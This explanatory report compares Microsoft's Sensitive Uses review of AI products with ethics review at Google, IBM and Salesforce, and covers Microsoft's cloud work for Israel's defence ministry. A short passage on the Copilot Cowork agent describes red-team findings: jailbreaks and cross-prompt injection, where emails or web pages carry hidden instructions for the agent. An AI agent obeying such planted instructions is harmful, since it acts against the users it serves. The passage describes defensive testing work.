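# Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review compared with AI ethics review at Google, IBM and Salesforce

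## How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use of AI

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program reviews individual AI products and customer projects that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or human rights, to decide whether the company should build or sell them. Google, IBM and Salesforce make similar decisions through their own review bodies. In this report, a review body is a committee or office inside a company that judges whether an AI product, feature or sale may go ahead, and on what conditions.

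In 2021, Reuters interviewed the AI ethics chiefs of Microsoft, Google and IBM for an article that Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control*. The companies acknowledged that five years earlier they had launched chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards, and had dealt with misuse or biased results through later updates. As political and public scrutiny of AI failures grew, Microsoft set up an ethics committee in 2017 to review new services from the start, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. The companies also told Reuters that acting responsibly was in their financial interest.

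In Microsoft's case-based review, reviewers judge each proposed use on its own facts and treat earlier decisions in similar cases as precedents. Microsoft (2021) explained in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* that it chose this approach because no list of rules written in advance could cover every complication that arises when AI is used in real social settings. Some precedents become what Microsoft calls red lines.

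### Which uses count as sensitive

A system needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any one of three criteria. The current wording comes from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), with an example for each:

- "A consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities." Microsoft's example is a system that prioritizes access to healthcare.
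- "Significant physical or psychological injury." The example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
- A risk that the system will "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights." The example is computer vision in public spaces, which could curb the right to assemble.

Because the review covers "misuse", a product team cannot avoid it by saying that it never intended the harmful use. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Microsoft witness gave a Canadian parliamentary committee further examples: systems that affect employment or education fall under the first criterion, and systems in critical infrastructure, or that vulnerable people might use, fall under the second.

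An older version of the list still appears in Microsoft's online training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*. Its first category covers AI that might directly lead to someone being denied a service such as housing, insurance or healthcare. The current wording seems to cover more, such as a system that ranks patients for treatment, which may change their lives without denying anyone a service outright.

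Microsoft distinguishes sensitive uses from "restricted" and "unsupported" ones. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary international reporting scheme, gives the definitions. A restricted use carries specific limits, usually on developing or deploying the system. The Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's AI policy and runs the Sensitive Uses program, writes the list of restricted uses and updates it periodically. For instance, according to the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft created new restricted uses after the European Union's AI Act prohibited practices such as social scoring, to match those prohibitions.

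An unsupported use is one that Microsoft can foresee but did not design or test the system for, or one that it advises customers to avoid. In its 2022 Impact Assessment Guide, Microsoft gives the example of using software that reads handwriting to check whether a signature on a form is genuine, which nobody built or tested the software to do.

A sensitive use goes to reviewers, while a restricted use is subject to an existing rule. That rule has varied in strictness. Under the 2022 rules, a team had to follow whatever requirements applied to the restricted use, which left room for conditional approval. Microsoft states in its 2026 report that deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed", but that statement concerns AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and deploys itself.

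### From report to ruling

The duty to report a case comes from the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for developing and deploying AI. Under version 2, which Microsoft (2022) released publicly, every team building an AI system completes an Impact Assessment early on, typically while defining the product's purpose. The assessment template guides the team through the definition of a sensitive use. If the system meets that definition, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements from the review. Teams must also recheck their systems against the definitions at least once a year.

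Microsoft rewrote the Standard in the year to mid-2026. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version combines core requirements that always apply with narrower ones for particular scenarios, which the company can revise as the technology changes. It also has a new chapter on AI applications from outside developers. Teams that want to deploy such an application must check whether it counts as a sensitive or restricted use.

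The older description, in the training module, is the fullest account of what happens after a report arrives. The module is undated, but its text goes back at least to 2024. According to the module, any employee who spots a sensitive use, whether in a sale to a customer or in an internal project, enters it in a central submission tool. The tool sends the case to the local Responsible AI Champ. Company leadership appoints Champs from engineering and sales teams to spread knowledge of the AI rules and spot problems.

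The Champ then investigates with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team. They gather the facts, follow a guided process for assessing the system's effects on individuals and society, and look for guidance in similar past cases. If they find none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents the case to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of the Aether Committee, through which Microsoft's scientists and engineers advise on AI. The working group recommends ways to deal with the risks. The case can then go to the Aether Committee itself, which advises the Senior Leadership Team. That team decides novel cases with high impact.

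Microsoft's more recent accounts differ on who does the reviewing. In its 2025 report, Microsoft describes a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team with backgrounds in fields including engineering, cybersecurity, international relations, social science and law. On complex cases, a Sensitive Uses Panel adds specialists in human rights, privacy and other subjects from elsewhere in the company. In its shorter 2026 account, Microsoft says that the Office of Responsible AI works with and guides product and customer teams, and that Champs still support day-to-day work. It mentions neither the Aether working group nor a series of steps for escalating cases, so it is unclear whether senior leadership still takes the hardest cases, or who has the final say when a product team and the reviewers disagree.

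Reviewers may ask for technical safeguards, for training and oversight of the people who will use the system, or for a narrower project. These requirements often go beyond the Standard's baseline. One example in the 2025 report is Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. It is off by default, and a radiologist must review and sign off on each draft before it can enter a patient's record. Reviewers have also told teams to drop projects that Microsoft could not deliver in line with its principles.

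Under Microsoft's 2022 rules, teams also set their own release criteria, for example on whether human overseers can do their job in realistic conditions. If a sensitive system misses one, the team must consult the Office of Responsible AI and write a plan for managing the gap until it is resolved. The provision on human oversight does not explicitly require the team to delay release.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, which sits above the program. The council meets quarterly, and its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft describes both bodies as overseeing the program as a whole, but does not describe either as ruling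 on individual cases.

Generative AI products, which produce text, images or other content, go through a separate review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated process directs them to the requirements that apply. Experts then give guidance. This review covers any generative product, whereas the Sensitive Uses program covers AI of any kind, based on how its use could affect people.

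The Emerging Technologies program covers AI capabilities that formal policy does not yet address. Microsoft says the program launched in 2025, but it had earlier reported that the Sensitive Uses team was already drafting early guidance in 2024 on audio systems, image editing and AI agents. More recent subjects include agents that operate a computer and assistants that remember earlier conversations. Such guidance can later become a requirement in the Standard. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* records that the memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, also went through a Sensitive Uses review.

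### The caseload

Microsoft reports over 1,900 submissions to the Sensitive Uses team since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Submissions in that last period averaged about 38 a month. In January 2021, the company had reported just over 200 reviews since July 2019, or about 11 a month.

More than 30 percent of the latest year's cases (over 135) involved AI agents or similar autonomy in office work. Nearly 30 percent (about 135) were custom projects for particular customers. Of these, nearly 21 percent (about 28) were in healthcare and life sciences, and 10 percent (13 or 14) were in financial services. The healthcare figure leaves out health products that Microsoft builds for general sale, so it understates how much medical work the reviewers see.

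Over the same twelve months, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, compared with more than 1,300 in calendar year 2024. Microsoft does not say how the 2,500 reviews relate to the 450. Some overlap is likely, because 77 percent of Sensitive Uses cases in 2024 involved generative AI, though the program still accepts systems of every kind.

Microsoft does not say how many of the 1,900 submissions it approved, approved with conditions or refused, or how many a Champ settled by precedent. It gives that kind of detail only for the individual cases it has chosen to describe.

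### Face recognition for police and prisons

The training module describes one customer's case under the older procedure. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft to develop a face recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved through the facility. An employee submitted all three uses for review. Microsoft says they touched on one or more of the sensitive uses but does not say which criterion each one met. Its list at the time named policing as an example under human rights. The Champ assessed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer, and all three requests went up to the Aether working group.

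The working group ruled on each scenario separately. It refused to support the traffic stops, and the customer dropped the idea. The group judged that neither the technology nor the setting it would be used in was mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. Identifying people in uncontrolled conditions can lead to wrongful arrests, and Microsoft cites research showing that AI misidentifies women and minorities more often.

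Microsoft agreed to design and develop a proof of concept, or trial version, for both prison uses. The conditions were human control over the system, a two-way feedback channel, training for the staff who would use it, and a promise from the customer to come back to Microsoft before deploying the system for anything else.

The case shows that the group can reach different decisions about the same technology in different settings. It is unclear which use the group rejected for traffic stops, because Microsoft first describes the request as checking drivers' identities and then as looking for "persons of interest". The difference matters because confirming that a driver matches a licence is a much narrower task than searching a watchlist for anyone who resembles the driver. Microsoft also does not name the agency, date the request or say whether the prison system ever went into use.

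In a similar but better documented case, Microsoft turned down a local California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. The company says this drew a red line against that use as early as 2018. The customer may be the same in both cases, though Microsoft does not connect them.

### Custom Neural Voice

Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost exactly like a real person's. It could restore speech to people with impairments, and companies have used it for characters in shops and online customer service. It could also let someone impersonate a speaker and deceive listeners, for example with a fake recording of a politician. Microsoft has published these risks but not the criterion that triggered the review.

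Natasha Crampton, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated the voice-copying product for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith. The panel approved a full release in February 2021. Euronews reported that the consent of the person whose voice was copied had to be verified, and that a team that included trained Champs had to approve purchases.

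According to *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022), the company restricted which customers could use Custom Neural Voice, set out acceptable uses in a code of conduct, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. In 2025 the service was still open only to approved customers, and Microsoft prohibited using it to impersonate political figures in ways that could mislead the public.

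This is also the clearest published example of Microsoft applying a precedent. In 2022 it said it would apply similar controls to its face recognition services, limiting them to customers and partners it manages directly and to uses it had defined in advance. Two years is a long time to debate one product, and Microsoft has not said what divided the panel, what settled the matter, or how many would-be customers were denied purchase approval.

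### Copilot Cowork

The more recent cases are Microsoft's own products, and the reviews look more like engineering work. Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account, such as sending emails with attachments and scheduling meetings. Microsoft says it qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. None of the three criteria mentions autonomy, so it is unclear why these capabilities led to a review. The Office of Responsible AI may be reviewing all capable agents for now, which would fit agents' large share of the caseload, but Microsoft does not say so.

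The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses. Together they identified these main risks:

- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the system into ignoring its safeguards;
- cross-prompt injection, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains hidden instructions for it;
- harmful content;
- inaccurate or unreliable work.

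The product team then ran its own tests and added safeguards to those already in Microsoft 365. Cowork asks the user to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. That exception could be wide, since people often tell an agent at the outset to send things. The agent can access only what its user can, and it flags suspected injection attacks. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, the functions that come closest to the first criterion.

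Microsoft released Cowork to an early-access program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it doesn't give the attacks' success rate or the baseline for the comparison.

### Copilot Health

People ask Microsoft's consumer products over 50 million health questions a day. Copilot Health is a separate space within the Copilot chatbot where they can combine such questions with their health records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft says the reason for the review is that health information is sensitive. The criterion on injury also seems to apply, since bad medical advice can hurt people, but the company does not cite it.

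The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks. The chatbot might give answers that did not rest on credible medical sources, or answers that were correct in general but wrong for the user because it had not asked enough questions. In Microsoft's example, a user mentions calf pain but leaves out a recent long-haul flight, a detail that could completely change the advice.

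The team dealt with the first risk by ranking sources with a credibility framework from the National Academy of Medicine and adding Harvard Health answer cards for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. To deal with the second, Copilot Health asks follow-up questions if the user consents. Clinical and safety experts helped design large automated tests, and members of the public and over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries helped evaluate the product. Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

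Microsoft has described this testing at length but has not given its results, including the error rate and what the clinicians objected to. It also does not say which measures the reviewers required and which the product team would have taken anyway. The same is true of Cowork. With Smart Impression a year earlier, the company at least said that the safeguards were a response to requirements from the Sensitive Uses team.

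## How Google, IBM and Salesforce handle the same steps

Google began reviewing AI projects in 2018, after publishing its AI Principles and a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. IBM's Responsible Technology Board, formerly the AI Ethics Board, reviews the company's projects. IBM dates the board's mandate to 2019, while the Reuters article on Euronews gave 2018.

Salesforce sells software that other companies use to manage sales and customer service. Its Office of Ethical and Humane Use sets AI policy and reviews products. Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (February 2025) dates its ethics advisory council and first AI principles to 2018 and says the company set up the office "six years ago", which would be late 2018 or early 2019.

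### How a case enters

Microsoft requires teams to report sensitive uses, while at Google any team could ask for advice. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, states that reviewers also looked through new research papers, product ideas and other projects. By 2022, most requests came through an internal website, according to the company's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). The teams behind Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant asked for reviews that year.

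An open invitation encourages teams to request a review early, while a design is still easy to change. But a team that sees no problem, or fears a delay, has little reason to request one. The reviewers also look for projects themselves, which must have caught some of these cases, but Google doesn't say how many.

Google now relies on launch reviews, which a model or product must pass before release even if no one has raised an ethical concern. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a system that routes application launches to expert reviewers. Requiring review closes the gap that voluntary requests left, but a check just before release may come after the team has made its main design choices. A custom project for a single customer may also never have an ordinary launch, and Google's account of its current forums covers launches but does not mention customer deals.

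IBM relies on "focal points", people in each business unit who look for ethical concerns in its projects and are the first contact for colleagues. A central board could not oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries alone, according to Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI*. Focal points also know their unit's products and customers. But a case may never reach the board if a focal point misses it or wrongly judges it to be low risk. IBM limits this danger with a list of uses that always need the board's approval.

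Salesforce product teams submit a request and answer questions about possible risks. The office scores the answers and prioritizes the highest-risk products. Scoring is consistent across teams and saves reviewers time, but the score depends on what the product team knows and chooses to write. In its 2026 fiscal year, Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities before deployment, according to its *Trust in the Era of Agents*. These reviews cover what Salesforce itself builds or uses. Customers then adapt the software to their own purposes, and Salesforce doesn't describe a similar review for each of those.

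### Who analyses the case

At Google, a central team of user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers made the first assessment. They compared the project with the AI Principles and with earlier decisions, a method Google likened to case law. They consulted experts inside the company or trusted advisers outside it when needed.

In 2022 the team adopted a framework that rated each risk by how severe, likely and frequent the harm might be. Reviewers also considered the harm of *not* launching a product, such as leaving doctors without a useful diagnostic tool. Weighing that harm is reasonable, but it also gives a product team an argument for almost any launch.

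The cases that reviewers consulted included both real ones and scenarios that employees on an ethics fellowship wrote about future problems such as deepfakes. Invented scenarios can prepare reviewers for a technology that has no record yet, but they can't show how a decision affected real people.

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* describes the review of a project with the same main benefit and main danger as Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice. Google researchers had written a paper on a speech system that could learn a new voice from much less data than usual. Reviewers allowed publication because the system needed better recordings than an impersonator could easily find online, and because listeners could still tell the copy from the real voice. Google decided not to release the code or the models. Both reasons for publishing depended on the limits of the technology in 2019,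 so the case would be a poor precedent for a better voice system.

IBM's focal points do much of the analysis themselves. Jonathan Reed, a freelance writer, describes the procedure in an article on IBM's website, *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, which draws on a case study by the research firm Gartner. The focal point asks who will use the system, whether it could cause harm or violate someone's rights, and whether it complies with privacy law and industry rules, and also looks at cases the board has already reviewed. Low-risk projects can move on quickly, while riskier ones get a formal assessment and go to the board. IBM (2024) adds that the assessment covers the data behind the system and unintended harmful secondary uses.

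Salesforce assigns the work to product managers in its Responsible AI and Technology team, which belongs to the ethics office. They meet with the product team, list what could go wrong, and rate each risk with and without safeguards. A separate testing team checks the safeguards when necessary.

One review published by Salesforce concerns an AI agent that emails potential customers and answers their questions. The reviewers worried that it might send messages no sales manager had read, so Salesforce delays the emails by default to let managers check them first. The reviewers also found that managers could not easily see all of the agent's work together, because the software stored each exchange in a separate customer record. Salesforce was still developing dashboards to fix this when it published the case.

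This close, practical work turned up a problem that a committee reading a summary might have missed. But reviewers who spend weeks helping a team fix its product may find it harder to conclude that the company should not build it. Salesforce's published cases do not show whether that happens.

### Who decides

Google's reviewers decided ordinary cases. The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives, handled the most complex cases and those that affected several products. Executives at that level can enforce a decision across the company, but they also have commercial goals, which may affect what they are willing to refuse.

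Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had two committees of its own. One reviewed the AI products that Cloud built, and the other reviewed early proposals for custom customer projects. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* described the second committee as four senior executives who all had to agree. Euronews described a deal review committee, nicknamed "Lemonaid", of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. The larger figure may include people who advised the four executives, or the membership may have changed.

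If all four members must agree, one member with doubts can hold up a deal. But if one member can also hold up a refusal, the most disputed cases will tend to go to more senior executives.

In September 2020, Google Cloud considered a project to help a financial company decide whom to lend money to. It expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. After weeks of discussion, the deal committee voted unanimously in October to reject the project because it concluded that a system trained on past data could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

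Google says the product committee had already rejected a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed that decision in mid-2020. The deal committee then considered several custom projects during 2020 and turned down "many" of them, so Google Cloud may have accepted others before it paused all such work.

In 2020, the ATRC also stopped Google from offering new services that read emotions. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters this was partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings.

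The arrangement Google published in February 2026 looks quite different. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications go through central expert risk reviews and several launch forums of their own. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes recommendations about the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Google does not describe the council as approving products.

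It is unclear whether the ATRC and the two Cloud committees still exist. Google does not name them among the 2026 forums, but it also does not say there that it closed or replaced them.

IBM's board has the final say on the riskier projects that focal points send up. In 2021 it consisted of about 20 department leaders, who together can spot problems that one department would miss. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board and, according to IBM, helps set how much risk the company will accept. IBM does not explain how the board votes or whether the committee can overturn its decisions.

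Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI ethics board refused. Christina Montgomery, then its co-chair, told Reuters that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database. The board had asked whether the client needed AI at all, a question that reviewers can easily skip when they focus on safeguards.

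Salesforce's review process is the least clear of the three. Its Ethical Use Advisory Council, which meets quarterly, includes executives, other employees, academics and people from civil society organisations. The council advises the ethics office on policy and products, and the office makes recommendations to company leaders. The council's outside members can question assumptions that employees share, but it has no stated power over an individual launch. A separate AI Trust Council of executives meets every two weeks to speed up decisions about AI products.

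In one documented decision, Salesforce approved a feature that summarises a student's records for a university adviser. Its reviewers had warned that summaries could repeat stereotypes from advisers' notes or contain false information that made a student miss an opportunity. The conditions included instructing the model to stick to facts, and advisers can edit a summary before saving it. Salesforce tested for bias, but the reviewers suggested further tests. The company does not say who approved the feature or whether those tests took place.

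### What a decision binds

A decision at Google could affect work well beyond the project that prompted it. After the credit-scoring refusal, Google Cloud adopted a policy against all custom work on creditworthiness until it could deal with the risks. The emotion ruling also led Cloud's other ethics committee, nicknamed "Iced Tea", to review an existing service in 2021. That service had sorted photos of faces by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015.

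Precedents also allowed exceptions. In 2018 the ATRC supported Google Cloud's proposal not to sell general-purpose face recognition and told the team to work on narrower products. The council later approved a tightly restricted service for recognising celebrities. In 2021 it allowed research on large language models to continue but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review. LaMDA, a language model for conversation, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022.

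Following precedent saves reviewers from arguing the same point again and makes decisions more consistent, but it can also repeat an early mistake in later cases. The comparison with case law is limited, because lawyers can read a court's reasoning and appeal against it, while outsiders see only the cases Google chooses to publish.

At IBM, a review sets conditions for the particular use, and focal points consult the board's earlier decisions. Reed does not say whether focal points must follow those decisions. If the decisions are only guidance, two business units could treat similar projects differently.

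Salesforce records ethical problems in the same system as software bugs. Each gets an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved problem can block or delay a launch. This puts the problem in front of the engineers who have to fix it. The system works less well for objections to a product's whole purpose, which engineers can't fix. According to Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI*, the company also tracks safeguards after release.

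After a sale, Salesforce relies on its acceptable use policy, the contract terms that set out what customers may not do with a product. In 2017 the company decided not to develop face recognition, citing concerns about accuracy, bias and privacy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in August 2025, also prohibits customers from submitting images to create or analyse face prints. Violating the policy is a material breach of contract.

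Contract terms can cover thousands of customers whose projects Salesforce never sees, but they have little effect unless the company learns of a violation and is willing to act against a paying customer. Salesforce's policy also makes customers responsible for deciding whether their use of the technology is safe.

### The four companies compared

Far less is public about individual cases at IBM and Salesforce than at Microsoft or, up to 2022, Google. IBM's refusal is known from an interview, and its current responsible technology page describes the board's mission and principles but no cases. Salesforce publishes a few product reviews, but these concern features it built or approved, not customers it turned away.

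| | Microsoft | Google | IBM | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Way in** | Teams must report uses that meet any of three criteria | To 2022: teams asked, and reviewers also looked for cases. 2026: review before launch | Focal points in business units; some uses always go to the board | Product teams answer questions, and the office scores the risk |
| **Deciders** | Office of Responsible AI, with a specialist panel; final say unclear | To 2022: reviewers, Cloud committees or the ATRC. 2026: launch forums | Focal points for low-risk cases, the board for others | Ethics office and company leaders; final say unclear |
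| **Outside members** | None described | None described on the ATRC; Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council, which only advises | None described | Yes, on a council that only advises |
| **Power to refuse** | Yes: face recognition at traffic stops | Yes: credit scoring | Yes: fever and mask detection | Can block or delay a launch; no published example |
| **Use of precedent** | Yes | Yes to 2022; not described in 2026 | Yes, though perhaps only as guidance | Not described; relies on written policies and standard safeguards |
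| **What is published** | Number of submissions and selected cases | Selected cases to 2022; mostly safety measures in 2026 | Procedure; one refusal, through Reuters | Number of reviews and selected cases |

### A tool that ranks patients

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that reads patients' records and ranks the people waiting for an operation by urgency. The outcomes below are inferences from the published procedures and earlier cases.

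Microsoft would have to review the project, because it gives systems that prioritize access to healthcare as an example of a sensitive use. Reviewers would probably ask for a clinician to check each ranking, as they did for draft radiology reports. They might also narrow the project, for instance to patients waiting for one type of operation.

At Google in 2021, a custom project like this would have gone to Cloud's deal committee. Google's Health Ethics Committee, which included experts in bioethics, medicine and law, could also have advised. The credit-scoring refusal would have been an obvious precedent, since hospital records can also reflect past discrimination. But reviewers might have treated this case differently because a good ranking could get urgent patients treated sooner. If the decision had affected several Google products, the ATRC would have taken it. In 2026, a standard product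 for hospitals would go through a launch review, but it is unclear who would review a custom project for one hospital.

An IBM focal point could hardly call the project low risk, since a mistake might delay urgent treatment, so the case would go to the board. If the board reasoned as it did about fever detection, it would first ask whether doctors could set the order just as well without AI. If they could not, it might approve the tool with conditions on the data and on who could use it.

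Salesforce's process would depend largely on who built the tool. If Salesforce built it as a product, the team's answers would presumably produce a high risk score, and reviewers would look for bias and errors before release. If the hospital built it on Salesforce's software, the acceptable use policy would apply instead. A person would have to make the final decision and consider more than the tool's recommendation, and patients would have a right to an explanation.

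The policy might even rule the tool out, because it prohibits customers from explicitly categorising people by health status or medical condition, and a ranking by urgency arguably does that. In its April 2025 filing under the Hiroshima reporting scheme, Salesforce also said that its generative AI tools were not intended for high-risk uses that could result in death or serious injury. Salesforce may therefore have the strictest written rule of the four companies, but the hospital would have to check its own compliance.

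## Whether the reviews change what is sold and how it is used

A company can run its review procedure carefully and still sell much the same things to the same customers. Four tests would show whether a review is effective:

1. Risky cases reach the reviewers.
2. The reviewers change or stop some of them.
3. The restrictions last, even when a valuable contract comes along.
4. The company finds out if a customer breaks the rules after the sale, and acts on it.

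A count of reviews meets none of these tests. Suppose two companies each review 450 projects in a year, roughly Microsoft's latest figure for sensitive uses. One refuses 30 and requires changes to another 200, while the other refuses one and approves the rest as submitted. Both can report 450 reviews. The count also leaves out risky projects that nobody submitted, conditions the company later dropped and customers who ignored the terms.

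Even the number of refusals needs interpretation. If a company's reviewers refuse few projects, its teams may have learned what reviewers turn down and stopped proposing it, which would be a success. They may instead have learned to make risky projects sound harmless. To tell which has happened, an outsider would need the reasons for the reviewers' decisions and some checks on how customers used the finished products.

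### The refusals that became public

None of the four companies reports how many projects its reviewers refused, though Microsoft and Google have described some individual refusals. The refusals of Google's credit-scoring project and IBM's fever detection are the best known because the companies' ethics chiefs told Reuters about them in 2021.

People who run an ethics program will naturally pick examples that reflect well on it. The companies also did not name the clients, so outsiders cannot ask the clients what happened. But the refusals show that reviewers could sometimes refuse a paying customer. Google's refusal is stronger evidence of this than IBM's, because Google wanted a foothold in that market. IBM announced six months after its refusal that it was ending its face recognition service, according to Biometric Update's *Ethics panels reject and delay biometrics, AI projects for Google,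 IBM, Microsoft*, so it may have given up little future business.

### Israel's defence ministry and Microsoft's cloud

Refusals happen before a sale. The most detailed public evidence about controlling use after a sale comes from Microsoft's work for Israel's defence ministry. The ministry buys software, professional services, AI services such as translation, and storage and computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

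In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

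The Guardian published a much more specific account on 6 August. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, used a segregated area within Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They said the unit's commander had won Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's support for the arrangement in late 2021.

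Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit planned to store, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). The same article says The Guardian also found that leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian also cited intelligence sources who said the military used the recordings to prepare airstrikes and identify targets.

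#### What Covington could and could not examine

On 15 August, Microsoft said its terms prohibited this kind of surveillance and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from technical consultants. It promised to publish the factual findings.

The investigators examined only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Microsoft has good reason to promise this, since a hospital or a newspaper could hardly trust a cloud provider that searched its files after every accusation. Without opening the files, the investigators could see how much storage the ministry used but could not tell whether the files were recordings of phone calls.

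On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

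Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported the same day in *Israel/OPT*. In public it has been more cautious, and neither Smith's message nor the final account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, states this outright. Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, but does not say how the ministry responded.

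On the fourth test, Microsoft did act against a powerful customer, but only after journalists had supplied the details, about three years after the storage reportedly began. Covington found its evidence in Microsoft's own records, so some of it was presumably already there when the first review found nothing wrong. The cut-off may also have done little to stop the surveillance, since Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to sources who spoke to The Guardian.

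#### The five follow-up steps

Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026. It announced five steps, some based on Covington's suggestions and some on its own ideas:

- strengthening its pre-contract review, a human rights check before the company signs a contract, for national security work;
- re-examining how it oversees security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
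- reviewing its policies on acceptable use and national security periodically, and when a project or the political situation changes;
- giving employees clearer guidance on what customers may do and when to take a question to someone more senior;
- giving employees more ways to report concerns, including a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

The new channel is part of Microsoft's existing portal for reporting misconduct. Employees can use it, anonymously if they wish, to report possible violations of the company's policies on developing and deploying technology. A Trusted Technology group follows up on reports and passes them to other teams where needed. Smith had already announced the channel and the stronger pre-contract review in an autumn 2025 message that GeekWire published in full.

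Microsoft had pre-contract review before the scandal but has not said whether anyone applied that review to the arrangement with Unit 8200, or what they concluded. A check at signing would miss later changes in use, so the periodic reviews may matter more for long contracts.

The step on security clearances also suggests that an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may know what a customer is doing but be unable to tell headquarters. In May 2026, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, was leaving, and several managers in its governance division had reportedly left too. The Decoder points out that Microsoft mentions none of these departures in its summary.

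#### Where the Sensitive Uses program fits in

It is unclear whether the Sensitive Uses team ever reviewed these contracts. Smith did not mention the program in his message, and in the final summary Microsoft discusses human rights checks and contract terms but not the program.

The gap matters because the remedy depends on what went wrong. If the team approved the AI services, it misjudged the risk or nobody checked that the customer kept to the conditions. If nobody submitted the work for review, the duty to report sensitive uses failed. Or much of the arrangement may have fallen outside the program, which covers AI but not ordinary cloud storage. A customer could then combine storage with translation and other AI services into a surveillance system that no reviewer had considered as a whole.

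#### The critics and Microsoft's answer

No Azure for Apartheid, a group that campaigns against Microsoft's work for Israel, called the investigation a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). After the September cut-off, Amnesty International noted that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes.

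On 7 December 2026, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent Microsoft a second warning, a year after its first. It argued there was a credible basis to conclude that Microsoft's contracts contributed to genocide and war crimes in Gaza. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups asked for the full factual findings Microsoft had promised, an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts that might contribute to violations of international law, and an end to any such business.

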